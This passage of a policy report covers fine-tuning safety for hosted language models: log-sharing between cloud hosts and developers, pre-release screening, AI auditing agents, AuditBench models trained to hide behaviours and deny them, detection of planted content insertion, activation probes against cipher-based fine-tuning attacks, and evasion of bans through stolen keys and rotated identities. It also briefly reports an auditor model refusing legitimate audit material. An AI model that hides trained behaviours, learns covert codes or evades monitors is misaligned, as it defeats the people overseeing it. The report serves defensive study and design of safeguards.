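A provider that supplies its model through a cloud host may have strict rules for customers but no way to see what they do. Microsoft states in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* that it does not share customers' logs or content with model providers, including "close partners like OpenAI", and that its services do not connect to those providers while a model is running. By that account, OpenAI will not see what people do with the fine-tuned GPT-4o models that Microsoft plans to keep running until March 2027.

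The statement does not hold for every model on Foundry. Anthropic says it is the data processor for Claude there, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Google Cloud, customers can buy Claude in two forms, with Google as data processor for one and Anthropic for the other. Different companies may therefore hold the logs of two customers who use the same model through the same cloud.

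| Model and host | Who handles prompts and outputs | What the model's developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No logs or content, according to Microsoft |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Data it handles as processor |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Retained data stays with Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Same access as on its own service |
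| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No retained prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No retained prompts or outputs |

Amazon and Anthropic changed their arrangement within a few months. Before June 2026, AWS did not pass prompts or outputs to the companies whose models it hosted. In its earlier abuse-detection rules, AWS reserved the right to send them classifier metrics (figures on what its detection software had flagged), so a developer could learn that abuse was rising without seeing an example. AWS also stated that it might run that software on tuned models.

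When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Bedrock customers who wanted to use them had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" in AWS's *Data retention*. This setting sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data within AWS objected strongly. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that AWS removed the wording about this transfer from its terms on 2 September.

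Under the newer rules, AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and may have its staff review what those checks flag. It keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models. It does not share the retained material with Anthropic or OpenAI. Some eligible customers can use the Claude models without retention until the end of 2026. After that, Anthropic plans to let organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, while its automated checks continue.

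This comes closest to a monitoring duty of anything in these documents, because AWS describes what it will do with the traffic, while most clauses describe what a company may do. But human review is only a possibility, and the rule covers only named models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* leaves all other Claude models under their existing settings, so a tuned version of an older one falls outside the 30-day requirement. For customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* promises automated checks and rules out human review.

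Google hosts its own Gemini models, so no information gets lost between a provider and a separate host, but its rules still leave gaps. According to Google Cloud, software first looks for suspicious activity, and Google may then log prompts to investigate. Under its current rules, customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from that logging by default. Google reserves a separate right to log both prompts and responses for the models it designates "Google Frontier Models". A tuned version of a less advanced model may therefore get less scrutiny if its owner has a Master Agreement.

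In most of these arrangements, the company that holds the logs decides whether to review them, and the developer depends on that decision. The developer may still have legal terms with the customer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that customers may have to accept the model seller's own licence. But the seller can hardly enforce that licence if it never learns of a breach, and it may be left with measures that affect every customer. InfoQ reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. This shows that a developer can have a model switched off on someone else's servers, but identifying one dangerous customer requires information that the host holds.

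Splitting the logs also weakens Anthropic's reason for keeping them. If an attacker spreads hundreds of attempts across Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's service, each company may see too few to recognise the pattern. A developer could address this by requiring its hosts to report flagged customers and to suspend a tuned model on request. AWS's documentation describes how AWS handles customer traffic, but it does not disclose whether AWS has made any such commitment to Anthropic or OpenAI.

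## Checking the training data and the tuned model before release

A provider that trains a customer's model on its own servers can check the job twice before the customer uses the result. It can screen the training file for harmful content, and after training it can give the tuned model test prompts and judge the responses. It then releases or blocks the model. Blocking a harmful model at this stage prevents harm, at least on that provider's service, but the provider may also block an honest customer's model by mistake.

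### From upload to release

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for OpenAI models that customers tune on Microsoft's cloud. Before training starts, software scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the types of harm. If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model, simulates conversations with it, and checks its responses for the same four types of harm. If too many responses are harmful, the customer cannot deploy the model and gets a message listing the types of harm found. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check.

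OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories. They cover illicit instructions, other forbidden advice, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, self-harm (with separate categories for instructions and expressions of intent), sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, propaganda, and two grades of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any one category fail. The customer can see which categories failed and decide what to change before retraining. OpenAI's guide does not mention screening the training file, although OpenAI may do so anyway.

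Neither company discloses its thresholds, so an outsider cannot work out how many harmful models pass or harmless ones fail. Microsoft's four categories also leave out fraud and malicious code, which OpenAI's "illicit" category probably covers at least in part. A model that a fraudster tunes to write like a particular bank has a good chance of passing both companies' tests, because business letters are harmless text.

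Telling customers what failed helps honest ones repair their models, but it also hints to dishonest ones what they need to hide. If failed jobs are free, a dishonest customer loses only time by trying again. A provider can limit this by counting each customer's failed jobs and having a person review customers who fail repeatedly. Microsoft logs only whether each model was deployable, which is enough to count failures, but a reviewer could not see the responses that caused them.

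OpenAI's procedure may also miss unsafe copies saved during training. Besides the final model, OpenAI saves usable copies from the end of each of the last three epochs, and its guide does not specify whether it tests them all. Safeguards can change during training, so an earlier copy may be unsafe even if the final model passes.

OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their purpose. Its Evals platform, which they can use for this, is scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI offers instructions for moving to another tool, Promptfoo.

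### False alarms

Some customers need harmful text in their training data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Ayala (2025) asked for help on a Microsoft forum after a fine-tuning job failed with the message "violence (70)". Ayala's organisation was training a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and the rejected examples were essential for this. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, and Ayala asked whether the approval could also cover training. Microsoft's documentation suggests it could not, because customers cannot change the thresholds for checking training data, which are separate from any custom filters.

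Blocking the training file seems too rigid. Microsoft had vetted this customer and trusted it with looser filters on a deployed model, where harmful output can reach people. It could have accepted the file and relied on the test of the tuned model to show whether the violent examples had made the model produce violent text.

In another case, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a new model had failed the safety tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. The fault seems to have been in OpenAI's test or its training system. A customer whose product depends on retraining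 every month has to plan for such failures.

These two user complaints do not show how common false alarms are. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives a better idea of how a content filter treats ordinary data. The researchers ran several datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public collection of training examples from Nvidia, including a passage about why people fear death. It flagged nothing in most of the datasets the researchers knew to be harmful. In one that mixed HelpSteer examples with a few harmful ones, it flagged only harmless examples.

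Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that defences are fundamentally limited if they judge training examples or responses one at a time. A provider can screen examples more effectively by measuring their effect on the model instead of their content, as *DataShield* does, although this method still judges examples one at a time. The calculation requires access to the model's internal activity, which a provider has but a customer of a closed model does not.

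### An AI auditor with access to the data and the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more flexible check, in which an AI agent examines the whole fine-tuning job and chooses what to ask. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, without special training, and told it to investigate a job and give a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent could read individual lines of the training file or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model. It could send the same prompt to the original model and the tuned one and compare the responses. It could also run a benchmark with a fixed set of 330 harmful requests, adapt those requests to what it found in the data, and write and run code. The researchers varied which of these tools the agent had.

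The agent audited eight harmful models, which the researchers had reproduced from published work, and five harmless ones. They had tuned the harmless models on Alpaca, HelpSteer, data about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. All 13 were OpenAI models tuned through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The researchers chose harmful models that evade existing checks, so the eight cases show that evasion is possible but not how often it happens.

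For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The researchers flagged every audit that scored at or above a cut-off. A lower cut-off detects more harmful models but also flags more harmless ones, so the table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
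|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and prompts | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, prompts, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, prompts, summary of the whole file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, prompts, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
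| Data, prompts, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data mattered most because the auditor could use it to work out what to ask. Some of the harmful models answered ordinary questions safely and misbehaved only when a prompt took a particular form. An auditor that had not seen the training examples was unlikely to guess that form, so prompting the models alone detected almost nothing. Reading the data alone did only slightly better than the standard benchmark at a 1% false positive rate, but far better when the researchers allowed no false positives. The data also made the other tools more useful. For example, the auditor could use it to adapt the benchmark, which raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7%.

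A provider that has the right to test tuned models but not to read the training data therefore misses much of what an audit can find. Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman worked when the study appeared, has the right to monitor the data but no express right to test the tuned model. An auditor limited to the data would have detected 23.1% of the harmful jobs in this study, less than half of what it detected with every tool.

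With all the tools and a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected each of the eight harmful models at least once. It did worst on a model whose training data showed no visible sign of the problem. It usually missed another model because only a small part of the training file was harmful, but found it when given a summary of the whole file. The auditor could often explain in its report what the training was meant to achieve, which would save a human reviewer a lot of time.

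### Why more tools did not always help

In the last two rows of the table, detection rises from 4.2% to 56.2% when the auditor can run code, but most of this apparent gain comes from a few audits of harmless models. At a 5% false positive rate, the two sets of tools perform almost equally well, and they tie on an overall measure of how well the scores separate harmful models from harmless ones.

With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false positive rate allows exactly one false alarm. In the version with every tool, one audit gave a harmless model a score of at least 9. Flagging scores of 9 and 10 therefore gives a 1% false positive rate and detects 56.2% of the harmful jobs. Flagging only scores of 10 would have avoided the false alarm but reduced detection to 6.2%. A provider choosing from these results might do better with the version that used the data, prompts and adapted benchmark,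 because its detection rate depends much less on a single audit. It detected 45.3% of the harmful jobs with no false positives and 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

Extra tools can cause false alarms because they help the auditor find real but minor weaknesses in harmless models. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its responses were not very coherent or useful. The teaching examples of insecure code could help someone write an attack. Tuning on the Alpaca dataset can weaken a model's safeguards, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can break the safeguards of a model that nobody has tampered with. Some alarms were wrong. The auditor gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

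Some of these "false positives" are therefore correct warnings about unsafe modification, counted as errors only because the researchers were looking for malicious jobs. A provider would do better with two scores, one for whether the tuned model is less safe than the original and one for whether the fine-tuner appears to have intended that. A high score on the first alone would call for a warning and another round of training, and the provider would have grounds to treat the customer as a suspect only if the second score were high.

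### Pooling ten audits

Scores for the same model varied between audits, partly because an agent can focus too much on a few training examples. Egler and colleagues therefore tried having ten agents each audit the job and a lead agent read their assessments. The lead agent could look up the full record of each audit and investigate further before giving the final score.

With access only to the data and the models, this version detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, while a single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%. At a 5% false positive rate, the gap was smaller: this version detected 55.8% and the single audit 40.4%. Pooling therefore helped most when no false positives were allowed, which is when a single stray score can lower the detection rate most. This is what one would expect if the lead agent was discounting scores that the other audits did not support.

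A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits would cost about $10, roughly 8% of the price of the job, plus the cost of the lead agent. That seems affordable for the average job, but the audit could easily cost more than the training for a customer who uses the minimum of ten examples.

### How far to trust the 1%

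The false positive rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 5.4%. But they were not independent. Twenty were of the same protein model, and they show how consistently the agent scores that model but very little about how it would score a customer's model tuned on legal contracts or medical notes. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same models on which they reported the results, so a provider that fixed the cut-off in advance and applied it to new customers would probably get a different rate.

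The detection rate could also change. The auditor may have recognised some of the harmful cases because earlier research had described them. Egler and colleagues suspect this is why the auditor gave one well-known type of harmful model some of its highest scores. They tried to distract the auditor and failed, but think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Results also depend on which model does the auditing. With access to the data and the models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly gave harmless models low scores but was poor at bringing out harmful behaviour. The researchers could not use Claude Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model, because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider that wants to use its best model as an auditor may have to exempt it from the provider's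 own rules. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might do considerably better.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can investigate a model without seeing its training data. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour.

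With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied prompts and returning all the responses together. When the agent used the same technique on its own, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier study's 56.2%, because a false positive rate could not be measured in *AuditBench*, where every model had a hidden behavior.

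The study by Sheshadri and colleagues helps explain why extra tools can disappoint. Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one technique, the agent never tried it. Tools could also distract agents. Those that received summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often, and their success rate fell to 30.9%. Some agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The summaries plainly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

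The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A provider should not assume that the models it checks will resemble the easiest group, because a malicious fine-tuner controls the training data and has a strong incentive to make the model hard to audit.

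*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) also does without the training data, but looks for a different harm, in which someone has trained a model to insert particular content, such as a name or a sentence, whenever it does a certain kind of task. The method compares the tuned model with the original on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects responses from both models and looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses to a task, the method flags the model.

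Among 108 manipulated versions of a small Llama model, the method identified the right task for 56. In many of the misses, the manipulation had barely worked. When the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, the method identified the right task for 45 of 53 models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of 48 others depending on the random seed. The false positive rate was therefore roughly 3% across 78 different clean models, a much broader test than one based on five.

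The method needed the original model as a comparison to keep false alarms down. When Sun and colleagues told it which task to examine and removed the comparison, it flagged 107 of the 108 manipulated models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. It also raised more false alarms when they searched all 141 tasks instead of three, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models and using about 31 times as much computing time. The remaining false alarms came from harmless habits that models had picked up in training. For example, one model tuned to write sentences from data used the word "record" in almost every response.

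Generating the tuned model's responses for one task took a little over two minutes on a high-end Nvidia processor, so the three tasks would take about seven minutes. When the rest of the training data was more varied, with 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the method identified the right task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. Examining ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but generating the responses took 3.3 times as much computation. The method does not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Its main advantage is that it requires only the two models' outputs and the probabilities of their most likely next words. A developer whose model is tuned on a cloud host's servers could use it without seeing the customer's training file, if the host let the developer query the tuned model.

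### How many flags would be right

As with vetting, even a good audit produces mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 50 are harmful. An audit with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 28 of the harmful jobs and about 100 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only about 22% of the 128 flags would be correct.

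The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table uses Egler and colleagues' detection rates with all tools.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | False positive rate | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% |
| 50 | 5% | 30 | 498 | 6% |
| 5 | 1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 1% | 281 | 95 | 75% |

No provider publishes the number of harmful jobs it receives, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality. If vetting turns away most of the people with bad intentions, fewer harmful jobs will reach the audit, and a larger share of its flags will be wrong.

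People could review all 128 flags, which would be better than blocking every flagged model automatically if four out of five flags were mistaken. The provider could also run a pooled audit on just the flagged jobs for perhaps $1,500, which might clear many of the harmless ones. Auditing all 10,000 jobs would cost more than $100,000 and, at a detection rate of 49.4%, find about 25 of the 50 harmful ones, at more than $4,000 each. That expense is easier to justify for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than for one that writes rude poems.

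A blocked customer may also change the file and submit it again. If every attempt independently had the same 56.2% chance of detection, a customer who made three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.562³). Real attempts would not be independent, because some kinds of harmful job are much easier to detect than others. Still, treating each submission as a fresh case gives persistent customers an advantage, so a provider should apply a lower cut-off to anyone whose earlier job it blocked for good reason.

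### Changing the training instead

A provider can also try to make harmful training data less effective, so that safety depends less on finding it. *DataShield* and the auditing agents all require someone to set a threshold and deal with the flags. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes SafeHold, a training method for models that write code. Before looking at the customer's data, the provider prepares its own safety prompts and a standard form of refusal. It then trains the model simultaneously to learn from the customer's examples and to keep refusing the requests it should refuse. The provider doesn't have to identify any harmful examples, and the researchers designed the method to work even if the whole dataset is harmful.

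This would also protect honest customers who would otherwise remove safeguards by accident. But the provider would have to alter every customer's training, even when the work is harmless, and check that each model still did the job the customer was paying for. The method works only while the provider controls the training process, so it cannot help when a fine-tuner trains the model on its own machines. It also would not stop the fraudster with the bank letters, whose requests give the model no grounds for refusal. The provider may discover the fraudster's intentions only by monitoring how the model is used.

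## Monitoring the tuned model in use and acting on what is found

Before release, a provider tests a tuned model with prompts of its own choosing. Once the model is in use, the provider can examine the prompts people actually send. A model trained to misbehave only when a prompt takes a particular form may pass every test, but its owner has to send such prompts to benefit from it, which gives the provider a chance to detect them. Monitoring can also reveal a harmful purpose when the model itself looks harmless. For example, a fraudster's model may write ordinary business letters, and the fraud becomes visible only when thousands of them ask strangers to confirm their passwords.

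Monitoring often detects misuse late. By the time a pattern stands out, a fraudster may have defrauded a hundred people. A provider can avoid the delay only by checking each request before releasing the response, so the check has to be fast and use little compute.

### From single requests to linked accounts

Checking requests one at a time works when they are openly harmful, but much misuse involves requests that are not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of a crime. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it believes belonged to a Russian-speaking malware developer. The model had refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that each had legitimate uses and, OpenAI thinks, assembled them elsewhere.

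A whole conversation reveals more than a single request because it includes what a person does after a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist then asked for a version that cited anonymous sources. A reviewer who saw only the second request would have had much less reason to suspect the motive.

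Some deception does not show up even in a full conversation. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to play romantic partners, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic concluded that nobody could have detected the deception from a single exchange. A fine-tuner could make such deception even harder to spot by training the persona into the model, because the prompts would then not contain the instructions.

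An account's history can connect requests made weeks apart. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Editing a report is harmless in itself, and the purpose of this one was clear only from the earlier request.

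A provider can recognize other operations only by looking at several accounts together. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that mostly worked on one technical task each, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. The accounts were active in the same narrow periods, and their combined work resembled a malware campaign that a security company had already described. An investigator can also link accounts through a shared email address, payment card or server.

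Stolen credentials make it harder to monitor tuned models and act on misuse. An API key is a password that lets software send requests to a model through a customer's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If someone steals a key that gives access to a tuned model, the thief's misuse will appear to the provider to come from a customer who has done nothing wrong.

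### Reading the model's internal activity

All these methods examine text. A provider that hosts the model can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations could expose harmful requests written in a code that the model had learned during fine-tuning. A filter that checks only the text may miss such a request.

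A benchmark called CIFR contains both harmful and harmless fine-tuning jobs. The harmful jobs train Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to understand and answer requests in seven codes. The harmless jobs train it for purposes such as general conversation, answering exam questions and predicting what proteins do. Without the harmless models, a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

Their monitor is a linear probe, a very simple classifier. It takes the activations from one middle layer of the model at the last token of the prompt, multiplies each by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses how to act on the score, for example by blocking requests above one threshold and sending those above a lower threshold to a reviewer. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

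Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on four of the codes and kept three for testing. They compared it with a general-purpose model (a version of Claude), with the tuned model judging its own input, and with OpenAI's moderation tool. They told both language models to look out for coded messages. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each code.

| Monitor | Average detection rate, seven codes | Lowest rate on any code |
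|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Tuned model judging its own input | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Separate general-purpose model | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Under 0.1% | 0% |

The probe's main advantage is that its lowest detection rate is higher. The separate model detected every harmful request in five of the seven codes, and it slightly outperformed the probe on two of the three codes that were new to the probe. But the separate model missed more than half of the harmful requests in one code that looks like ordinary writing. An attacker can choose the code, so the lowest rate is the better guide to security. Asking the tuned model to judge itself has a further weakness, because the person under suspicion supplied its training data.

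The probe needed varied training data. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to the training set improved it greatly. The researchers also trained one probe on activations from many tuned models, and they consider this essential to its success on new codes. This approach would suit a provider with thousands of customers, since it would not need a separate probe for each.

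The false positive rate is much less clear. Youstra and colleagues call it "low to moderate" and show it only in graphs. On the harmless tuned models, the probe classified at least 99.6% of prompts correctly, but those tests mixed harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the figure is not a false positive rate. The exact rate matters in practice because, on 100,000 harmless requests a day, the probe would raise 100 false alarms at a rate of 0.1% and 1,000 at a rate of 1%.

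The test also included no harmless coded prompts, so the detection rates cannot establish whether the probe recognised harm or only code. If it recognised only code, an honest company that tunes a model on its own compressed record format might trigger it constantly. One experiment suggests that the probe does detect something about harm. When the researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had learned, the model's willingness to answer a harmful request in plain English changed.

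They then removed that direction from the data, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. Each of the first 100 or so directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Information about harm therefore seems to be spread widely through the activations, and a single probe could miss a request that shows up mainly in directions the probe does not use.

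Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it. They dropped two stronger codes from the benchmark because the model could not learn to use them, but they expect future models to manage more sophisticated ones. The probe would not catch the fraudster's letters, which contain nothing that resembles the harmful requests it was trained on. Providers do use probes, however. Anthropic expanded its "probe detections" after studying accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, though it did not connect that work with fine-tuning.

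### Choosing a response

Because so many flags could be false alarms, a provider should not ban anyone over a single one. The more damage a mistake would do, the more evidence the provider should require.

| Response | Evidence the provider should have | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn the fine-tuner** | A few flags, or a failed repeat of a safety test | The customer spends time checking |
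| **Restrict use**, for example with stricter filters or lower limits | Repeated flags of the same kind, or use that does not match the stated purpose | The product becomes slower or less useful |
| **Block the tuned model** | Tests or logs that trace the harm to this model, whatever the customer intended | One product stops working |
| **Suspend the account** | Credible signs of serious harm in progress, even if the cause is still uncertain | All the customer's products stop for a time |
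| **Ban the customer** | A person's review of evidence of deliberate misuse by the account holder | The customer loses its tuned models for good |
| **Tell other providers or the police** | Records that an outsider can check, and a legal basis for sharing them | The customer may lose access elsewhere or face an investigation |

A provider does not have to work through these responses in order. If someone seems to be using a tuned model to plan an attack, the provider should suspend the account immediately and investigate afterwards. For accidental damage, as in the school app, a warning or a temporary block on the model is usually enough.

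Some restrictions also give the provider evidence of misuse. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, it can require an identity check, and it bans accounts that fail. Most honest customers can pass such a check in a few minutes, so failing it suggests that the customer is breaking the rules.

A ban requires more care because someone else may have sent the requests with a stolen key. The provider should first find out whether the customer's own systems sent them, and if not, replace the key and leave the account open. In the fake-dating case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps evaded app store review, and told other AI companies which of their models the operators had used. Reports to authorities can be routine where the content itself is illegal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content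 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for reports of child abuse.

Over the same six months, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3.3% of the number of appeals. A low rate could mean nearly all the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely change a decision. Anthropic could find out which by having outsiders review a random sample of rejected appeals.

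A useful appeal starts with a notice that names the rule, the tuned model and the approximate dates, without revealing exactly what triggered the detection. Someone who did not make the original decision should then review the logs and the customer's explanation. The provider should keep the tuned model and the evidence until the appeal is over, because winning does little for a customer whose model has been deleted. Businesses with live products need an answer within days. If the provider reverses a ban, it should tell every company and authority it had warned about the customer.

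### What happened after the bans

OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts than this, but studied only those for which it had enough detail.

Automated detection was only one source of leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic found the propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with bans on a network of scammers in Cambodia. WhatsApp carries messages to victims that OpenAI never sees, so each company held part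 of the evidence.

The people in these cases used ChatGPT, ordinary Claude models and, in one romance scam, OpenAI's API. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes any of them as misusing a model tuned on a provider's servers. General models were apparently good enough for their purposes. The cases are therefore indirect evidence about fine-tuners, although a banned fine-tuner can return in many of the same ways.

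In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" and banned its accounts. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had banned new accounts that were trying to continue the operation. By then, the operators were generating fewer images with OpenAI's models and appeared to be making videos with other companies' tools. They still had little success with the public, and their main account on X had 172 followers.

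Others switched to different models. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 to someone whose earlier operation OpenAI had shut down the year before. After ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it, and the same user's reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines.

In the largest example, which involved a different kind of fine-tuning, Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's responses to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

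Anthropic also reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Strong protection on the newest model can therefore push misuse towards older ones, including tuned versions that receive less monitoring.

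The number of bans does not measure how much harm a provider prevented. Nearly 5,000 bans in the Alibaba case affected what Anthropic regards as a single organisation, which carried on. If the same person returns ten times and the provider catches every account, the count goes up by ten. Some banned users were also having little effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts whose posts drew almost no response from real people, so removing them cannot have prevented much persuasion.

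These reports describe individual cases of banned customers returning or moving to another provider but give no rate for either, and no published study seems to have measured displacement between AI providers. A group of providers could measure part of it by comparing identifiers of banned customers in a form that conceals their names. For minor breaches, they could also randomly assign customers a warning or a short suspension, then compare how often each group reoffended at any of the companies. Both methods would miss people who had moved to models on their own machines.

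### The price of coming back

A ban works well against someone with only one identity, but someone with several can keep trying, like the blocked customer who resubmits a training file. At the same 56.2% detection rate, and if attempts are independent, someone with three identities again has an 82% chance of getting through at least once, and someone with ten has a 99.7% chance.

The cost of an identity matters as much as the detection rate. Each attempt has a 43.8% chance of success, so the person needs about 2.3 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.438). If a usable identity costs $20, access costs about $46. Access would cost $400 if the detection rate rose to 95%, and almost $2,300 if the detection rate stayed the same but an identity cost $1,000. Identity checks can help to raise the price of an identity, though one criminal group that Anthropic investigated had automated ways to defeat them on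 other websites, and someone using a stolen key avoids the checks completely.

Someone who gets through the checks once can still be caught later. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching an account in any week, the account lasts ten weeks on average, and a $20 identity costs only $2 per week of access. A ban is more expensive for someone who depends on a hosted tuned model, because they lose the model along with the account. They have to pay for training again, which cost $120 for the average job in the study of auditing agents, and may have to pass another check before release.

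The results change considerably if the provider can link the attempts:

| What the provider does | Chance that someone with three identities gets through or stays in |
|---|---|
| Treats each attempt as a new customer | 82% |
| After catching one attempt, recognises the person 80% of the time on each later attempt | 53% |
| After catching one attempt, always recognises the person | 44% |
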